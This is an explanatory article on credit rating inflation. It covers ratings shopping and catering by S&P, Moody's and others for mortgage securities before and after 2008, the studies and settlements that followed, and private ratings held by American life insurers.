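For mortgage securities, rating inflation mostly means too little protection beneath a given grade. An agency could favor a bank by letting it put more of a mortgage pool into the AAA slice. If AAA bonds pay 5% interest and BBB bonds pay 8%, moving $5 million from the middle slice to the top one saves the bank $150,000 a year. The top slice is still rated AAA, but the slices below it now absorb losses of only up to 15% of the pool, down from 20%.

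### How a bank hired its raters

*Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* (Chu, 2013) reports that about twenty banks dominated the sale of commercial mortgage bonds between 2000 and 2010. An agency that annoyed one of these banks risked losing a series of fees. A bank with a mortgage deal could credibly threaten to leave an agency, while a company issuing its own bonds gained little from such a threat because S&P and Moody's would rate them anyway.

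1. The bank sent several agencies a proposed structure. For commercial mortgages these were usually S&P, Moody's and Fitch.
2. Each agency gave a preliminary reading, or "shadow rating", mainly of the loss protection it wanted beneath the AAA bond. It charged little or nothing for this.
3. The bank argued with any agency that it thought too strict.
4. It then chose which agencies to hire, usually two, because many investors wanted two ratings. The deal had to satisfy the stricter of the agencies it hired.
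5. The hired agencies published their ratings and collected their fees. Afterwards a separate surveillance team at each agency monitored the bonds and could downgrade them.

Sources differ on whether agencies learned their rivals' preliminary readings. People in the commercial mortgage business told Chu that they never did. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, write that a CDO banker might selectively pass on one agency's indications to another. They also quote two former Moody's managers who gave evidence to the federal inquiry into the crisis. Gary Witt said that bankers were "more than willing to use the threat of dropping an agency". Eric Kolchinsky recalled that after he rejected one especially questionable CDO, the banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

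Banks customarily got two ratings for each deal, which limited what they could gain from shopping alone. Suppose the three agencies require 18%, 20% and 24% protection. The bank hires the first two and sells the deal with 20%, the middle figure. If all three agencies are honest and as likely to be too strict as too lenient, the middle figure is right on average. A bank that needed only one rating could have used the 18%. Investors are still worse off than they may think, because two agencies picked at random would often have included the one requiring 24%. But if AAA bonds had too little protection on average, the agencies' own requirements must have been too low.

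### What the agencies' staff wrote

In April 2010 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing on the rating agencies' part in the financial crisis. The hearing exhibits, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), include dozens of internal emails from S&P and Moody's. The subcommittee chose the passages quoted in the exhibits' index.

Several of the S&P emails link lost business to rating criteria. In May 2004 an employee wrote that S&P had "just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS deal to Moody's" because of its criteria, and warned that the issue could affect future deals. (RMBS are bonds backed by home mortgages.) That August, staff arranged to discuss changing the criteria for real estate CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In a May 2006 email about another change in criteria, the writer warned that S&P's ratings could end up five notches behind Moody's,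 which would "kill your resi biz".

The most damaging email concerns LEVELS, S&P's model for home mortgages. In March 2005 an employee wrote that S&P could have released a new version months earlier if it had not had to "massage" its subprime and Alt-A figures "to preserve market share". (Subprime loans go to borrowers with poor credit, and Alt-A loans fall between subprime and prime.) The employee added that S&P had known for some time that its protection requirements for the lower grades, BBB and below, were too low. The employee didn't say that the AAA requirement was wrong, but CDOs were full of the lower-rated slices.

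Moody's tracked its market share closely. Its derivatives team had 96% of its market in 2003, above its target of 95%. In October 2007, when the market was already collapsing, an employee noted that the firm's share of CDO deals had dropped to 94% and asked whether this was a reason for concern. Another employee had warned in 2006 that banks would use any concession against Moody's in later deals. In June 2007 Moody's agreed to a revised fee for a CDO on the assumption that the other side would help find "some middle ground with respect to the ratings".

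Some staff objected. In June 2005, an S&P employee wrote that issuers should be told plainly that the criteria were not negotiable, and that bending them to win a deal "is putting the entire S&P franchise at risk". Two years later, an S&P employee predicted that if the firm ever collapsed as Arthur Andersen had, it would be because of arrogance, since he had never seen a more ethical organisation.

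The subcommittee was looking for evidence of competitive pressure and filed many of these emails under that heading, so the emails can't show how common such pressure was. An email about a lost deal also doesn't prove that any particular bond was rated too high, and an agency that loses business over its criteria may have good reason to check whether they are too strict. The emails do show that people at both firms thought about market share when they discussed ratings. The LEVELS email describes a case where concern about market share delayed a correction the writer believed was necessary.

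### Whether a second rating made a bond safer

Shopping and catering lead to different predictions about bonds with only one rating. If banks shop among honest agencies, a lone AAA suggests that the bank asked other agencies and they refused to give one, so bonds with two AAA ratings should do better. If agencies cater to banks by adjusting their standards to keep them as clients, a second AAA is little evidence of a bond's quality.

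Benmelech and Dlugosz found some support for shopping when they followed 30,499 slices of structured securities, the assets inside their 534 CDOs, until January 2008. After they adjusted for the slices' age and type, slices with one rater were about 6 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, and slices that only S&P had rated did worst. Without that adjustment, slices with one rater had the lowest downgrade rate, at 13%, compared with 16% for those with two and 22% for those with three. In line with the adjusted result, an earlier study by the bank Nomura, covering 1990 to 2001, found fewer defaults when both S&P and Moody's rated a bond.

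Shopping of this kind can explain only a small part of the collapse. More than 80% of the slices had two or three raters, and only about 6% had one. Even if shopping caused the whole difference, it would account for at most about 140 of the 4,938 downgrades in the sample. Benmelech and Dlugosz also doubt that shopping caused the collapse. They add that a bank could get lenient ratings from two agencies if it could threaten each one with hiring only the other.

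Griffin and colleagues found the opposite about the value of a second rating. They studied 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA bonds. Both S&P and Moody's had rated about 85% of that amount. Where both rated a bond and at least one gave it AAA, the two agencies agreed 96% of the time.

Investors valued the second rating enough to accept a yield about 0.04 to 0.05 of a percentage point lower on AAA bonds from deals that both agencies had rated. For a CDO of average size, even the smaller figure added about $1.5 million to the price, three times the typical $500,000 fee. Yet these deals were more likely to have an "event of default", which occurs when a CDO misses an interest payment or fails another test written into its contract. Griffin and colleagues found that, with the year, type of assets and initial yield held constant, the odds of such an event were a little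 under three times as high for deals rated by both agencies as for deals rated by only one of them.

Benmelech and Dlugosz looked at the assets inside CDOs and stopped in January 2008, before the worst downgrades, whereas Griffin and colleagues looked at the CDOs themselves and followed ratings until June 2010. When Griffin and colleagues repeated their tests on only the kind of CDO that Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied, they still found that deals with two ratings did worse.

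That makes it hard to believe that two AAA ratings independently confirmed a deal's quality. But it isn't strong evidence of catering by itself. Only 11% of the deals in the sample were rated by just one of the two agencies, and the gap appeared mainly in deals from 2006 and 2007. Griffin and colleagues also raise the possibility that banks sought two ratings for their weaker deals because they planned to sell them to less sophisticated investors. Comparing each rating with the one the agency's own model produced would give better evidence on catering.

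### Going beyond the model

Griffin and colleagues could make that comparison for 716 CDOs, using reports in which both agencies disclosed their assumptions. The agencies' estimates of default probability for the same deal differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57%. When the researchers ran S&P's model with both sets of assumptions, Moody's were more lenient in 63% of the deals. The agencies still gave AAA ratings to nearly all the same bonds.

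They could do so because neither agency had to follow its model exactly. If the model supported an AAA slice of 70% and the agency approved 80%, the agency had adjusted the result upward by 10 percentage points. Agencies sometimes have good reasons for this, such as a skilled manager or extra safeguards in the contract, but those reasons shouldn't depend on the results of a rival's model.

The adjustments depended on the rival's model. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10 points larger than S&P's model did, S&P went about 7 points above its own model's result. When S&P's model allowed the larger slice by 10 points, Moody's went 3.5 points above its own. Both estimates control for how risky the pool looked. Without that control, a bank that always asked for an 80% AAA slice would produce a similar pattern, because a stricter model would need a larger adjustment to reach 80% whatever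 the rival's model allowed.

If rivalry caused the adjustments, an agency should respond when its rival is more lenient but not when its rival is stricter. The evidence for this is mixed, because S&P also made lower adjustments when Moody's was stricter, and the statistical tests cannot clearly separate the two responses with all the controls included. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks designed their deals around Moody's model. The actual AAA slices were on average 6.5 points from the size that Moody's model supported and 8.4 points from the size that S&P's supported. A bank that sized a bond to suit Moody's would sometimes ask S&P for a smaller AAA slice than S&P would have allowed. This explanation is plausible, but it is also plausible that S&P was instead taking account of information that Moody's model already included.

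Later downgrades make the innocent explanation less likely. When S&P's adjustment was one standard deviation larger, the odds that it would later downgrade the CDO further were roughly double. At Moody's they were 30 to 40% higher. If the adjustments had reflected useful extra information, CDOs with large ones should have held their grades as well as the others. S&P also tended to downgrade more than Moody's did on deals whose assets S&P had originally considered riskier. Investors had not asked for higher yields on bonds with large adjustments, so they probably hadn't noticed the adjustments.

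These tests have weaknesses. Moody's didn't disclose its model's results, so Griffin and colleagues had to rebuild them from its published methods. Any error in the rebuilt results affects both sides of the comparison for Moody's and could make its response to S&P look stronger than it was. Downgrades are also the agencies' own judgements and don't measure losses directly. Still, after the bonds were sold, the two firms that had agreed on AAA went back to their original disagreements, which fits catering better than any other proposed explanation.

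### An auction for the AAA grade

Researchers can also detect catering by inferring what the agencies believed from how they competed. *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings* (Chu and Rysman, 2019) models the hiring of raters for commercial mortgage bonds as an auction. Each agency "bids" the share of the pool it is willing to call AAA, and the bank picks the highest bids. A higher bid makes an agency more likely to win the job, but exaggerating the quality of the loans harms the agency, for example by damaging its reputation.

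In Chu's earlier version, and leaving aside an agency's recent market share, an agency chooses its exaggeration s to maximise

P(s) · (1 − s²)

P(s) is the chance of winning the job, and the 1 is the value of winning it. Because s is squared, a small exaggeration reduces that value very little. Suppose an honest agency wins half the time, and each 0.1 of exaggeration adds 5 percentage points to its chances. Its best choice is s = 1/3, which wins two times in three and raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.59. If exaggerating didn't improve its chances, it would be honest. If all three agencies exaggerate equally, each wins as often as before, but investors get less protection.

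Outsiders see only the final size of the AAA bond, so Chu also inferred the agencies' beliefs from the reports that hired agencies send to investors just before a sale. These reports show how far an agency marked down the lender's figures for the properties' income and value. By then the agency had the job, so it had little reason to distort the reports. Chu combined these markdowns with the AAA sizes to estimate how the agencies bid, and then calculated which beliefs would have made those bids the best choice.

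For 591 deals issued between 2000 and 2010, the agencies' estimated beliefs implied an average expected loss of 3.7% on the AAA bonds. That corresponds to Moody's Baa3, the lowest investment grade and nine notches below AAA. Baa3 is an inference from the model, and no analyst wrote it down for these bonds. It depends on the agencies having bid exactly as the model assumes, and on the assumed shape of the cost of lying. The expected loss on a senior bond is also very sensitive to the estimated risk of the pool, so a modest exaggeration about the loans can shift the implied rating by many notches.

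Chu's simpler results don't depend on the auction model. Loans whose income figures the agencies had marked down more were more likely to default, even among deals with the same AAA protection. A 10% markdown was associated with a default rate about 6% higher. So the size of the AAA bond did not fully reflect what the agencies knew about the loans. Chu also found that agencies with a smaller share of recent deals asked for less protection. An agency whose share of the previous ten deals was 10 percentage points lower asked for almost 1 percentage point less protection. This suggests that agencies short of business relaxed their standards to win more.

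Chu and Rysman's published study also found an important distortion in favour of issuers, which shrank after the crisis. The main version covers only the protection beneath the AAA bond, because that figure mattered most to a bank, but they also tried a version in which agencies set terms for the lower slices.

### Faulty models, bad loans and capital rules

The agencies could have made serious mistakes even without pressure from clients. Their models gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, which would make borrowers default together. Two credit risk specialists warned in 2003 that such models left out the shared effect of economic shocks. S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries defaulted independently, which analysts at the bank Wachovia called "outdated and implausible".

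When raters compete, a modelling mistake like this can win them business. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that S&P updated its CDO criteria in December 2005 and put bonds from 18 deals under review. S&P was the only rater for 14 of those deals. Issuers had apparently recognised that S&P's model was the most lenient and chosen it for that reason. S&P may not have meant to favour anyone, but it would have lost business by correcting the model sooner.

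Bad loans and false information also contributed. Lenders relaxed their standards, and some mortgages were riskier than their paperwork showed. An S&P email from November 2007 listed fraud as one likely reason for the unexpected losses. The commercial mortgage market is a useful comparison because its loans changed much less. Stanton and Wallace (2010), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009*, found that defaults on commercial mortgages stayed in line with those of the 1970s and 1980s, and that lenders priced comparable loans as they had before. They blame the collapse of the bonds mainly on rating agencies that had let loss protection fall too low. Worse loans can't be the main explanation in that market, though honest overoptimism might be.

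Capital rules increased demand for high ratings regardless of the underlying risk. *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2012) reports that after regulators loosened capital rules, yields on AA and AAA commercial mortgage bonds fell significantly relative to corporate bonds. Buyers who could hold less capital against these bonds were willing to accept less interest. Benmelech and Dlugosz doubt that rules explain why banks created so many AAA bonds, because AA bonds were scarce even though money market funds could buy them too. They suggest that some investors treated AAA as riskless. Under either explanation, agencies still had to grant the ratings, and buyers who cared mainly about the rating itself gave them less reason to refuse.

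These explanations are compatible with catering, and they probably account for more of the losses. Going 7 points beyond a model is a serious lapse, but when nearly every BBB slice in a CDO's pool fails, another 7 points of protection does little for its AAA bond. A model that treats those failures as almost impossible does far more damage than the adjustment on top of it. Competition also contributed to the model's damage if it delayed a correction, as the LEVELS email suggests, but one email isn't enough to establish how much the new version would have reduced the losses.

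### Downgrades and settlements

Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 986 Moody's downgrades of structured securities in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008. The average downgrade grew from 2.5 notches in 2006 to 5.6 in 2008, and almost a third of the 2008 downgrades were of securities rated AAA. In 2002, the worst recent year for corporate bonds, the average corporate downgrade was only 1.8 notches.

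The share of securities that Moody's downgraded is less certain. Benmelech and Dlugosz put it at 6.7% for 2008, based on 442,908 rated slices at the start of the year. But elsewhere in the same paper they say 111,988 were outstanding, and their whole database since 1982 contains only 179,760. If 111,988 is correct, Moody's downgraded about 26% of the slices in under nine months. By February 2009, financial institutions had written off $520 billion, of which $218 billion came from CDOs of asset-backed securities.

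Legal penalties came much later. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged in an agreed statement of facts that its business relationships with issuers had influenced when it tested and introduced updates to its CDO model. This supports what the emails suggest about delayed corrections. Moody's settled similar claims in January 2017, roughly ten years after giving the ratings, also without admitting liability. It paid almost $864 million, about 38% of its 2007 revenue.

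## Ratings of commercial mortgage securities after the crisis

Congress had begun to open up the ratings business with a 2006 act, before the mortgage bonds failed. The act's stated purpose, quoted by Baghai and Becker, was to improve ratings by "fostering accountability, transparency, and competition". By 2017, seven agencies had joined S&P, Moody's and Fitch on the SEC's list, according to an administrative judge's decision in the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2017). The judge also explained that newcomers could get work rating commercial mortgage bonds because issuers usually bought two ratings. One typically came from the three established agencies, but an issuer might not care which agency supplied the other.

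The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 dealt more with the agencies' conduct. It required each recognised agency to maintain effective internal controls over how it applied its methods. It also ordered several studies, including one on the agencies' independence and one on other ways of paying them (SEC, *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations*, 2011).

The most radical proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their raters. In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board overseen by the SEC would assign an agency to give each structured security its first rating. An agency could no longer win that job by asking for less loss protection than its rivals. The final act replaced the amendment with a study, and told the SEC to set up an assignment system afterwards only if it found one necessary or appropriate. The SEC asked for public comments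 in May 2011, and its staff recommended a round-table discussion in a December 2012 report. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013 but did not adopt a rule.

The proposal lapsed because Congress had left the decision to the SEC, which never acted on it. Issuers of structured securities therefore kept choosing their raters, from a longer list than before. There were also reasonable objections to the proposal, since agencies with guaranteed work have less reason to improve and investors might mistake an assigned rating for an officially approved one. The board could have rewarded agencies with accurate records, but it would have needed years of defaults to identify them.

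### The ratings S&P withdrew

S&P's troubles after the crisis began with "fusion" deals, which are commercial mortgage deals that combine many smaller loans with a few large ones. They made up more than a third of commercial mortgage deals from 2011. Under criteria S&P published in June 2009, the AAA bonds in a typical fusion deal needed lower-ranked bonds worth 19% of the pool to absorb losses first.

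S&P's model predicted which loans would default by comparing each building's income with the payments due on its loan. Late in 2010 S&P changed how it calculated those payments. It had been using a rate higher than the one in the loan contract, to imitate bad economic conditions, and now it used the average of the two. Suppose a building is worth slightly less than its $10 million loan and brings in $750,000 a year. (The numbers are illustrative.)

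| Rate used for yearly payments | Payments | Income divided by payments | Does the model predict default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed, 8% | $800,000 | 0.94 | Yes |
| Average, 7% | $700,000 | 1.07 | No |
| Contract, 6% | $600,000 | 1.25 | No |

With fewer predicted defaults, the AAA bonds needed a smaller cushion. S&P used the new method for eight deals between February and July 2011 without telling investors, and the reports it published before each sale still showed ratios from the old method. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2018) reports that in seven of the eight deals, the cushion was 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points smaller than the disclosed method would have required, a reduction of 25% to 55%.

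One of the last of these deals was a $1.5 billion sale by Goldman Sachs in July 2011. S&P gave a preliminary AAA to bonds with a cushion against losses of only 14.5%, and investors asked why the cushion was so low. On 27 July S&P said it had found conflicting methods of calculation and was reviewing its criteria. The next day, after investors had already agreed on prices, it withdrew its ratings and the sale collapsed. One analyst thought no agency had ever withdrawn a commercial mortgage rating so late.

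S&P said a month later that the conflict wasn't significant and that it would resume rating these bonds, Financial Advisor reported. But no issuer hired it for a fusion deal for more than a year. S&P lost the business because issuers and investors no longer trusted it, which is the kind of penalty that is supposed to keep agencies honest. It is less clear what they were punishing, because investors had reason to object to the thin cushion, while the issuers had lost a sale when S&P retracted a generous rating. An agency could learn from this episode either to be strict or to stand by a lenient rating once it has given one.

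The motive for the original change is also uncertain. The SEC's enforcement lawyers accused Barbara Duka, who ran S&P's commercial mortgage group, of easing the method to attract issuers. After a nine-day hearing, the judge found no evidence that she had a commercial purpose. He concluded that she believed the change was justified but had carelessly failed to make sure that investors were told. A Supreme Court ruling on the appointment of such judges later entitled her to a new hearing, but she settled in December 2018 on the basis of negligence, with a penalty of $7,500. The method did favour issuers, but what S&P did next is better evidence that it changed its ratings to win clients.

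### The new criteria of 2012

In June 2012 S&P proposed new criteria that looked slightly stricter, with a target cushion of about 20% for AAA bonds in a typical, well-diversified deal, up from 19%. The SEC's *In the Matter of Standard & Poor's Ratings Services* (2015) describes S&P's own tests on eight deals that met its definition of typical, except that six had too few loans to count as well diversified. The cushions ranged from 14.8% to 21.3% and averaged 18.8%. Those six deals would have needed even smaller cushions if they had been well diversified.

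The new criteria therefore weren't obviously looser than the old ones. An average of 18.8% is close to the earlier target and well above the 14.5% that had alarmed investors in 2011. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Revised Rating Criteria Would Lower Credit Enhancement for Some CMBS Deals* (2012) reports that S&P expected its proposal to make no difference to three-quarters of these deals and to raise some ratings while lowering others. But Baghai and Becker point to a new way of valuing buildings and to "qualitative overlays", which gave analysts more discretion over the cushion. Some investors called the result lenient, and one told Reuters that S&P seemed to be buying market share.

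S&P's defence of the 20% figure is more troubling. The agency often used the Great Depression as the test that a AAA bond should survive, so it had a senior employee study how commercial mortgages performed in that period. His early estimates of losses were above 50%, and he put them at about 29.5% after finishing his own analysis. At that level, AAA bonds with a 20% cushion would lose about 12% of their principal. He wrote in his notes that he was "not sure of justification" for the 20%.

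After discussions with the group that would rate new deals under the criteria, he left out defaulted loans that had taken more than three years to resolve, including many of the worst. His results then supported 20%. The published article also drew on mortgages made between 1900 and 1935, many of which had escaped the Depression. It didn't adequately explain these choices. He complained privately that the article had become a "sales pitch". In a later self-evaluation, he praised his part in it and wrote that he had to balance the best theoretical solution against the best business one.

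S&P neither admitted nor denied this account. If it is accurate, the commercial side only had to question the assumptions behind an unwelcome answer, without ordering a particular one. Each of those assumptions could pass for a technical choice.

S&P published the final criteria in September 2012, and within weeks J.P. Morgan hired it to rate a fusion deal. By June 2014, S&P had used the criteria to rate about 25 new deals.

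In January 2015 the SEC (2015) announced three settlements in which S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million, plus $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. The largest sanctions were for the undisclosed method of 2011. According to JD Supra, S&P had to pay a $35 million penalty, return $7 million, and stop rating fusion deals for one year. It paid another $15 million over the Great Depression article and the inaccurate description of its criteria. A trade journalist predicted in GlobalCapital's *The SEC banned who from rating what?* that the ban would have little effect, since issuers and investors had already adapted to doing deals without S&P.

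### S&P and other raters of the same bond

Baghai and Becker tested whether S&P's ratings became more generous by comparing them with the grades that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same tranches. When two agencies grade one bond on one date, a difference between them can't come from the quality of the loans. The 2016 draft of their study covers 3,678 ratings from 153 fusion deals that closed between 2008 and 2014, of which S&P rated 32. They number the grades from 1 for AAA downwards, so that a lower number is better, and estimate

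rating = a × (1 if S&P and after July 2011, otherwise 0) + tranche effect + rater effect + quarter effect

The last three terms are fixed effects like those in Becker and Milbourn's regressions, and the tranche effect controls for the bond's actual risk. The remaining number, a, measures how far S&P's ratings moved relative to its rivals' after the failed deal. If S&P had always agreed with its rivals and then began grading one bond in ten a notch higher than they did, a would be −0.1.

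Before July 2011, S&P had not disagreed with either of the other two agencies on any tranche they both rated. Afterwards, its ratings were more generous.

| Bonds compared | S&P's shift relative to Moody's and Fitch |
|---|---|
| All fusion bonds | 0.09 of a notch higher |
| Excluding bonds that every rater graded AAA | 0.23 higher |
| Deals from 2010 to 2012 only | 0.22 higher |
| Issuers with a large market share | 0.14 higher |
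| Issuers with a small market share | 0.03 higher, not significant |
| Large deals | 0.11 higher |
| Small deals | 0.04 higher, not significant |

The shift was between 0.1 and 0.3 of a notch, depending on the version of the test. The published article, *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), also concludes that S&P eased its standards relative to other raters while its number of deals partly recovered.

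As a placebo test, Baghai and Becker looked at other types of commercial mortgage deal, for which S&P used separate methods and had kept its clients. S&P's grades for these deals did not change significantly relative to its rivals'. This makes it unlikely that the whole firm had become more optimistic about commercial property, or that Moody's and Fitch had both become more pessimistic. But S&P was not necessarily strict in those markets. By 2014 it was rating 75% of deals with a single borrower, partly because its method allowed a more optimistic view of a building's future value than Moody's did, according to bankers quoted by Financial Advisor. Issuers there already preferred S&P's standards, so it had less need to relax them.

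The difference between important and unimportant clients is weaker evidence than it looks. The result was significant for one group and not for the other, but that doesn't prove the two groups differ, and Baghai and Becker don't report a test of the gap. When they compared bonds of the same deal and seniority instead of the same tranche, S&P's shift was almost identical for large and small deals, at 0.14 and 0.13 of a notch, though the estimate for small deals was less precise. The contrast between issuers is stronger evidence because it is large in both comparisons.

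Selection is a larger problem, because the data contain S&P's grades only for deals on which an issuer hired it. An issuer nervous about using S&P again would have had most reason to do so when S&P's preliminary view was unusually favourable. This shopping by issuers would then make S&P's published grades look generous even if S&P had never inflated any. Comparing identical tranches removes differences between bonds, but it can't recover the grades S&P would have given to deals it didn't win.

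Baghai and Becker acknowledge that S&P's higher grades may have been right, since its new criteria may have been more accurate and its rivals too cautious. They couldn't test which agency had judged better, because no fusion deal sold between 2011 and 2014 had defaulted when they wrote their 2016 draft. But greater accuracy would not explain why the difference in grades appeared only in the market S&P had lost, and only after that loss.

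S&P recovered only part of its lost business. Relative to its rivals and to the period before the lock-out, the share of deals it rated was about 70 percentage points lower during the lock-out and still 43 points lower afterwards. More generous grades may have helped it recover, though it could also have won deals by cutting its fees. The evidence fits the idea that an agency with little business left to protect gains more from leniency better than it fits the idea that losing clients makes an agency more careful.

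### Newer agencies and their established rivals

The years after the crisis also tested whether agencies inflate ratings when they can earn little from doing so. Banks had sold about $18.5 billion of commercial mortgage bonds by early August 2012, compared with a record $232 billion in 2007, according to Bloomberg figures in Treasury & Risk (2012). Agencies had less to gain from pleasing any one issuer, but the established ones also had less reputation to lose.

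In *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall*, Flynn and Ghent (2018) studied the agencies that entered the market for structured securities in this period. The entrants gave higher ratings than the established agencies, often by several notches. These gaps are many times wider than the gap between S&P and its rivals. A new agency needs clients and has no established reputation to protect, so it may accept a greater risk of being wrong. By contrast, S&P was stricter than the incumbent when it began rating insurers. But a strict rater is less useful to a bank that can redesign its bonds to earn a grade.

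The difference was greatest for interest-only tranches. Their holders receive leftover interest from the pool but no repayment of principal. Loan defaults can reduce that income without the bond missing a promised payment, so it isn't obvious what a AAA rating on such a bond should mean. Agencies can disagree widely about this in good faith, and an issuer can choose among them.

Flynn and Ghent also found that the established agencies became more generous in the types of product where the entrants had a larger market share. Strict ratings from the established agencies would increase the entrants' share by driving issuers to them, so Flynn and Ghent used measures of market share that the established agencies' ratings could not have influenced. They still call the evidence only suggestive. They also found that the established agencies' ratings were higher where issuers shopped around more for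 ratings.

Moody's later loosened its standards for deals with a single borrower, a market that S&P and the newer agency Morningstar had dominated. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies approach a crossroad in CMBS* reports that critics saw this as a bid for market share, while Moody's argued that few such deals had ever defaulted. Such a change is hard to interpret because both could be true, and an agency that is losing business has a reason to look for evidence that its standards are too high.

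Home mortgage bonds give a less consistent picture. In a working paper for the European Central Bank, van Breemen, Fabozzi and Vink (2022), in *Intensified competition and the impact on credit ratings in the RMBS market*, compared ratings of the same tranches in 4,190 bonds sold in Europe and the United States between 2017 and 2020. DBRS and another small agency, Kroll, had by then become large in this market. In the first half of 2020 Kroll rated 52% of American mortgage-backed securities and DBRS 32%. (The shares of all agencies add up to more than 100% because most bonds have several ratings.)

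When Moody's share grew, Kroll gave higher grades than Moody's to the bonds they both rated, as one would expect of an agency under pressure. But between Moody's and DBRS, whichever agency gained share gave the higher grades. Competitive pressure doesn't easily explain the DBRS pattern, because the agency under less pressure was more generous. Shopping explains it if issuers turned to whichever agency happened to be more generous and its share grew as a result.

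Smaller agencies, Kroll in particular, also gave better ratings to the bonds of larger issuers. That is consistent with agencies catering to large issuers, but the study measures differences between agencies and doesn't test which predicted losses better. Van Breemen and colleagues also cite Morkoetter and others (2017), who instead found no evidence that agencies biased their ratings to gain market share.

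### Two compulsory ratings in Europe

The European Union tried to limit ratings shopping directly. Since 2013 it has required issuers of structured securities to obtain and publish at least two ratings. It also requires agencies to send their ratings to a regulator, which publishes them on a website where investors can compare them.

Requiring a second rating only partly solves the problem of shopping if the issuer can still ask a third agency. In the earlier example of three honest agencies whose errors are at most a notch, the best grade was on average 0.67 of a notch too high. If the issuer has to publish two grades, it hides the lowest, and the two published grades are on average 0.33 of a notch too high, half the original exaggeration. An investor who relied only on the lower published grade would be protected from shopping, but not from agencies that relax their own standards.

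In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of rating shopping and catering in the yields of 12,469 European tranches issued between 1998 and 2018. They treated complete agreement among a bond's raters as a possible sign of catering, and a small number of ratings as a possible sign of shopping, since the issuer may have discarded others. Investors who suspect either practice should demand a higher yield on such bonds. After the reforms, investors no longer priced agreement as a risk, but bonds with fewer ratings still showed signs of shopping. A smaller American study of 622 CDO tranches, by Owlett and Yu (2016), also found that catering had diminished but shopping had not.

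These yields reflect what investors feared, which may differ from what agencies did, so catering may have declined or investors may have stopped worrying about it. Agreement between agencies is also hard to interpret, because two honest agencies will usually agree about a simple, safe bond. Karimov and colleagues leave open whether the new rules or the general shock of the crisis caused the change, and many bonds already had two ratings before the rule required them.

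### Investors' response and the value of a notch

Investors sometimes resisted, and their questions led S&P to withdraw its ratings in 2011. When J.P. Morgan brought S&P back in October 2012, it hired three other agencies for the same deal, which some investors took as an attempt to reassure them. Issuers later began to leave the stricter agencies off the riskier bonds in a deal. GlobalCapital reports that investors demanded higher yields on such deals, but that the practice continued.

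If issuers kept doing this, they presumably gained more from the better grades than they lost to the penalty. Some buyers noticed that an agency was missing and charged for it, while others probably only needed a grade that met their rules. Karimov and colleagues found that even after the reforms, buyers of European AAA bonds still seemed to rely heavily on the rating itself.

In the 2008 J.P. Morgan deal described earlier, each notch between the AA-plus and BBB-minus bonds corresponded to about 1.1 percentage points of loss protection. By that rough measure, S&P's shift of 0.23 of a notch on the lower-rated bonds would equal about a quarter of a percentage point of protection, or $3 million in a deal of $1,166 million. That is a small change in risk for a typical holder of these bonds, but it matters more at the investment-grade threshold, unless buyers' rules count only the lower of two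 grades.

But differences in notches can miss most of the leniency. AAA is the highest grade, so an agency that would have given it to a bond with a much smaller cushion looks as strict as its rivals. The comparison also misses any leniency the agencies share. In the first half of 2011, S&P used its undisclosed method, which cut the cushion by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points in most of the deals it affected. In the 2008 deal, a cut of that size would have moved the lowest AAA bond down five to seven notches. Yet whenever S&P and Moody's or Fitch rated the same fusion bond in those months, they gave it the same grade.

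## Private ratings bought by American life insurers

American life insurers now hold almost half a trillion dollars of bonds with *private letter ratings*, which the rating agency discloses only to the issuer or to selected investors, and which insurance regulators accept in place of public ratings. Buyers of mortgage bonds could see the grades and compare one agency's with another's. The insurer that buys a privately rated bond often pays for the rating too, so this market is a test of whether payment by investors removes the conflict of interest.

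### How a grade sets an insurer's capital

A life insurer collects premiums, promises payments that may fall due decades later, and invests most of the money in bonds. State regulators require it to hold capital, meaning assets beyond what it owes its policyholders, to absorb losses. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, coordinates the rules. The insurer multiplies each bond's book value by a risk factor that depends on the bond's credit rating.

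Until 2021 the NAIC sorted bonds into six broad categories, and every bond from AAA to A-minus had the same factor. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that insurers therefore had a reason to buy the riskiest and best-paying bonds in each category. The NAIC then replaced the six categories with twenty, roughly one for each notch. The amounts below are for a $100 million bond, before an adjustment for how diversified the insurer's portfolio is.

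| Rating | Capital required before the reform | Capital required after |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $390,000 | $160,000 |
| A-minus | $390,000 | $1.02 million |
| BB-plus | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB-minus | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

The reform made many small rating errors valuable to insurers. Suppose the bond deserves a BB-minus rating but an agency rates it BB-plus, two notches higher. Under the new rules, the insurer needs almost $2.9 million less capital and still earns the yield of a BB-minus bond. Under the old rules, the same error would not have reduced the capital requirement, though an error that crossed into a better category, such as from BB-plus to BBB-minus, would have reduced it by $3.2 million.

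If the bond fails, the insurer's shareholders lose first. But they also gain most from the generous grade while the bond performs, because the insurer earns the higher yield with less of their money tied up. Losses beyond the insurer's capital fall on the people who hold its annuities and life policies, and on the state guarantee funds that cover those policies up to a limit. Policyholders don't choose the rating agency and usually can't see its report.

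### A tenfold increase in seven years

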